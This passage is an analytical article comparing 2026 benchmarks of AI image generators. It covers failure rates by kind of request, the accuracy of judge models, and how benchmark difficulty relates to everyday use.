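Nano Banana Pro scored 84.8 but still averaged 0.5 unmet requirements and 0.8 added faults per image. If these 1.3 faults were spread across images at random, e^(−1.3), or 27%, of the images would have none. Faults tend to cluster in the harder pictures, so the real share of images without faults is probably higher, but it could still be less than half.

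The 2.5-point gap between the two leaders means little. Nano Banana Pro beat FLUX.2 by 50 points on the mailbox prompt and lost by 42 on a swimming race with starting blocks numbered 5 to 8. When scores on single prompts differ that much, an average over 48 prompts can easily be off by several points.

Abdoli and colleagues didn't have people check the marks, which may contain errors. They write that all four generators got the address on the mailbox right, but the marks for Ideogram's image include a penalty for a missing digit. A Gemini model did the marking, and one of the generators, Nano Banana Pro, is a closely related Gemini model. The researchers left out prompts that a provider refused and a fifth generator they had planned to include.

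### Prompts for artists, and prompts that need facts

Two other benchmarks from 2026 test skills that matter in professional work. For *Qwen-Image-Bench*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) worked with artists at Alibaba to write 1,000 prompts in Chinese and English for uses such as posters, storyboards and game design. They recruited 80 annotators with art-school degrees and trained a judge model on more than 130,000 images marked by these annotators. The judge scores up to 56 aspects of each image, giving 0 points for a clear defect, 60 for a pass and 100 for excellent work.

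GPT Image 2 came first of 18 generators with an average score of 64.7, and Nano Banana Pro came fourth with 59.5. These averages are not pass rates. If every mark is 0 (a fail), 60 (a pass) or 100 (better than a pass), the share of passes for an average of S lies between S/100 and S/60, capped at 100%. An average of 64.7 could therefore mean that anywhere from none to about 35% of the marks were failures.

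The range is more informative for low scores. The best score for human anatomy was 20.9, so even that generator had a clear defect in between 65% and 79% of the images where anatomy mattered. The best score for physical logic was 31.9, which gives a range of 47% to 68%. These rates seem high for generators that people use every day. The researchers found that the judge's ranking of the 18 generators agreed closely with a ranking by experts (a correlation of 0.92), but this doesn't show whether the judge is too harsh.

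*KnowVis* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether generators correctly show the facts that a picture depends on. For example, an image of a convex lens must show parallel rays of light meeting at a point, whether or not the prompt explains this. Each case has a short list of required facts, and an image passes only if every one is right.

The researchers compared the marks of their judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, with people's marks on 480 images from six generators. People accepted 183 of the images, or 38%, calculated from the reported percentages. The judge accepted 44 of the 297 images that people rejected and rejected 13 of the 183 that people accepted, so it was too lenient, unlike GenOlympiad's judge, which was too strict.

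Yu, Wang and colleagues also rewrote 240 of the prompts to state the necessary facts outright, which raised the pass rate from 27.1% to 40.8%. If the judge made the same kinds of mistakes here, people would have accepted about 16% of the images before the rewriting and 33% after. Some failures therefore came from not knowing or not using the facts, but most images were still wrong when the prompt supplied the facts.

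The most striking result in this experiment is that the pass rate for facts the original prompt left unstated doubled from 33.3% to 66.7%. It is also the weakest result, because the published percentages fit a group of just three prompts, in which case the improvement would be one image.

Nano Banana 2 came first of ten generators in KnowVis, but the researchers ran it with web and image search switched on, which is an advantage in a test of knowledge. Midjourney V7 came last in the main ranking despite its attractive pictures. The generator from KlingAI, the company behind the study, came ninth, so there is little sign that the company tilted the test in its own favour.

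### Why the scores range from 10 to 85

Hu and colleagues also quote results from two narrower benchmarks. *GenExam* (2025) uses tasks from school and university subjects, such as history, music and biology. *MathGen* (2026) tests mathematical pictures, such as angles and graphs of functions. The table compares all these results.

| Generator | Prompts | What the score counts | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
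| GPT-Image-2 | GenOlympiad: 801 prompts that defeated other generators | Images with everything right | 10.2% |
| Nano Banana Pro | GenOlympiad | Images with everything right | 23.9% |
| Six generators together | KnowVis: 480 prompts that depend on facts | Images with every required fact right, according to people | 38% |
| Nano Banana Pro | GenOlympiad | Part marks for each image | 40.0 |
| Nano Banana Pro | MathGen: mathematical pictures | Images that pass | 53.7% |
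| Nano Banana Pro | Qwen-Image-Bench: 1,000 prompts for creative work | Average of marks of 0, 60 and 100 | 59.5 |
| GPT-Image-2 | Qwen-Image-Bench | Average of marks of 0, 60 and 100 | 64.7 |
| GPT-Image-2 | GenExam: exam-style tasks | Images with everything right | 74.6% |
| Nano Banana Pro | 48 hard descriptions of photographs | Weighted points, less penalties | 84.8 |

The choice of prompts explains the biggest differences in scores. GPT-Image-2 scored 74.6% on GenExam and 10.2% on GenOlympiad, although both count an image as correct only if everything in it is right. The scoring method also matters. Nano Banana Pro's scores of 23.9 and 40.0 are for the same images, and its 84.8 would fall a long way if one missing element counted as a failure.

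Even the ranking of the generators changes between benchmarks. GPT-Image-2 beats Nano Banana Pro by five points on Qwen-Image-Bench, but Nano Banana Pro passes more than twice as many prompts on GenOlympiad. A poster designer and someone making scientific diagrams could sensibly choose different generators.

### Which failures have become rare, and which persist

The typical failures of image generators in 2022 were miscounting a few objects, misspelling a short word and putting a colour on the wrong object. The best generators now seldom make these mistakes.

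Short text has improved most clearly. Wang and colleagues tested lettering on objects such as first-aid boxes, and four of the six generators wrote the whole text correctly and in the right place in 97% to 99% of images. Gemini 2.5 Flash Image did so in only 59%, mostly because of errors in Chinese text. Small or incidental text is still a problem, since garbled text was the most common added fault for all four generators that Abdoli and colleagues tested.

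Simple counts and colours are nearly as reliable. GenEval tests little besides these and positions, and people rejected only 3% to 7% of the images that Gemini 2.5 Flash Image made for its prompts. Colours or materials on the wrong object weren't among the most common failures of any generator in the photograph study. FLUX.2 scored 93.2 on a prompt for a kitchen with exactly four chairs and two stools, a combination of counts that Parti almost never got right. But that is one image, and Hunyuan 3.0 scored 3.6 on the same prompt. Wrong counts were still the most common unmet request for both leaders, so counting gets harder again when a prompt specifies many things.

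The table lists failure rates by kind of request. Each is for the best image generator in the test unless it says otherwise.

| Request | Where the prompts come from | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| A short text on an object | Lettering test | 1% |
| One or two kinds of object with a simple count, colour or position | GenEval, with people as judges | 3% to 7% |
| A text whose meaning clashes with the object it is on | Lettering test | 13% |
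| Correct human anatomy | Qwen-Image-Bench | 65% to 79% |
| Plausible physics | Qwen-Image-Bench | 47% to 68% |
| Text under strict rules | GenOlympiad | 58% |
| A picture that depends on facts | KnowVis, six generators together | 62% |
| Spatial and 3D reasoning | GenOlympiad | 82% |
| Large counts and exact measurements | GenOlympiad | 83% |
| World knowledge | GenOlympiad | 86% |
| Physical consistency | GenOlympiad | 86% |

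The third row shows how often semantic leakage occurred, meaning that the text changed the rest of the scene. Across all six generators, it affected 18.1% of images when the text clashed with the object and 1.2% when the two matched. It was just as common in images with perfect lettering.

The GenOlympiad rates are high partly because of the filter, but generators show similar weaknesses on other tests. They also struggle with physics on Qwen-Image-Bench, which was not filtered for prompts that generators had failed. In the photograph study, Ideogram 3.0 scored 28.0 on a prompt that needed a mirror reflection to make three snail shells appear as six. Position was the second most common kind of request that Nano Banana Pro failed to meet in that study, and on GenEval 2 even the best generator placed objects correctly only 60% of the time. Generators make factual errors on both GenOlympiad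 and KnowVis, though GenOlympiad's rate includes prompts about current events, which a generator without web access could only guess at.

Evidence is thinnest for large counts. GenOlympiad groups them with exact angles, proportions and instrument readings, so the 83% doesn't measure miscounting alone. One of its prompts specifies 35 objects, and the researchers' examples include a tree trunk with exactly 47 rings. None of these tests reports the latest generators' accuracy at each count, as the earlier one did for Stable Diffusion 2.1.

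### What would ordinary users see?

Ordinary users can't tell from any of these rates how often to expect failures. Language models wrote most of the prompts, which people then checked or rewrote, and the photograph descriptions were captions rather than requests. *ImagenWorld* has realistic tasks but tested older generators, and Arena's votes don't measure failure rates.

*WeGenBench* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to sampling everyday requests. Half of its 4,000 prompts are general ones meant to reflect what people ask for, and the researchers, mostly at Tencent's messaging service Weixin, used data on real traffic to decide how many to give each of 16 subjects. Portraits and people make up 19.7% of the Chinese prompts, while no subject exceeds 11% of the English ones. The prompts are also closer to ordinary length, with a median of 27 words for the English ones, against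 169 for GenOlympiad.

The difficulty of the prompts doesn't match real use, however. Liang and colleagues rated them on five levels, from one or two plain objects up to scenes that need physical common sense or complicated interactions. They put 57.3% of the prompts in the top two levels because easy prompts don't distinguish strong generators from one another.

Suppose a generator fails on 2%, 5%, 10%, 25% and 60% of prompts at the five levels. These rates are invented, but the shares in the second row come from WeGenBench.

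| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Overall failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rate | 2% | 5% | 10% | 25% | 60% | |
| Share of WeGenBench's general prompts | 6.3% | 12.0% | 24.4% | 39.7% | 17.6% | 24% |
| Share among users who mostly ask for simple things | 40% | 30% | 20% | 8% | 2% | 7.5% |

The same generator would fail more than three times as often on the benchmark as in everyday use. If a benchmark publishes a failure rate for each difficulty level, anyone who knows how hard their own prompts are can do the same calculation.

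The companies that run the generators could skip the calculation by testing a random sample of their users' requests, as the print shop did with its orders. With 1,000 requests, they could measure a failure rate of 10% to within about two percentage points.
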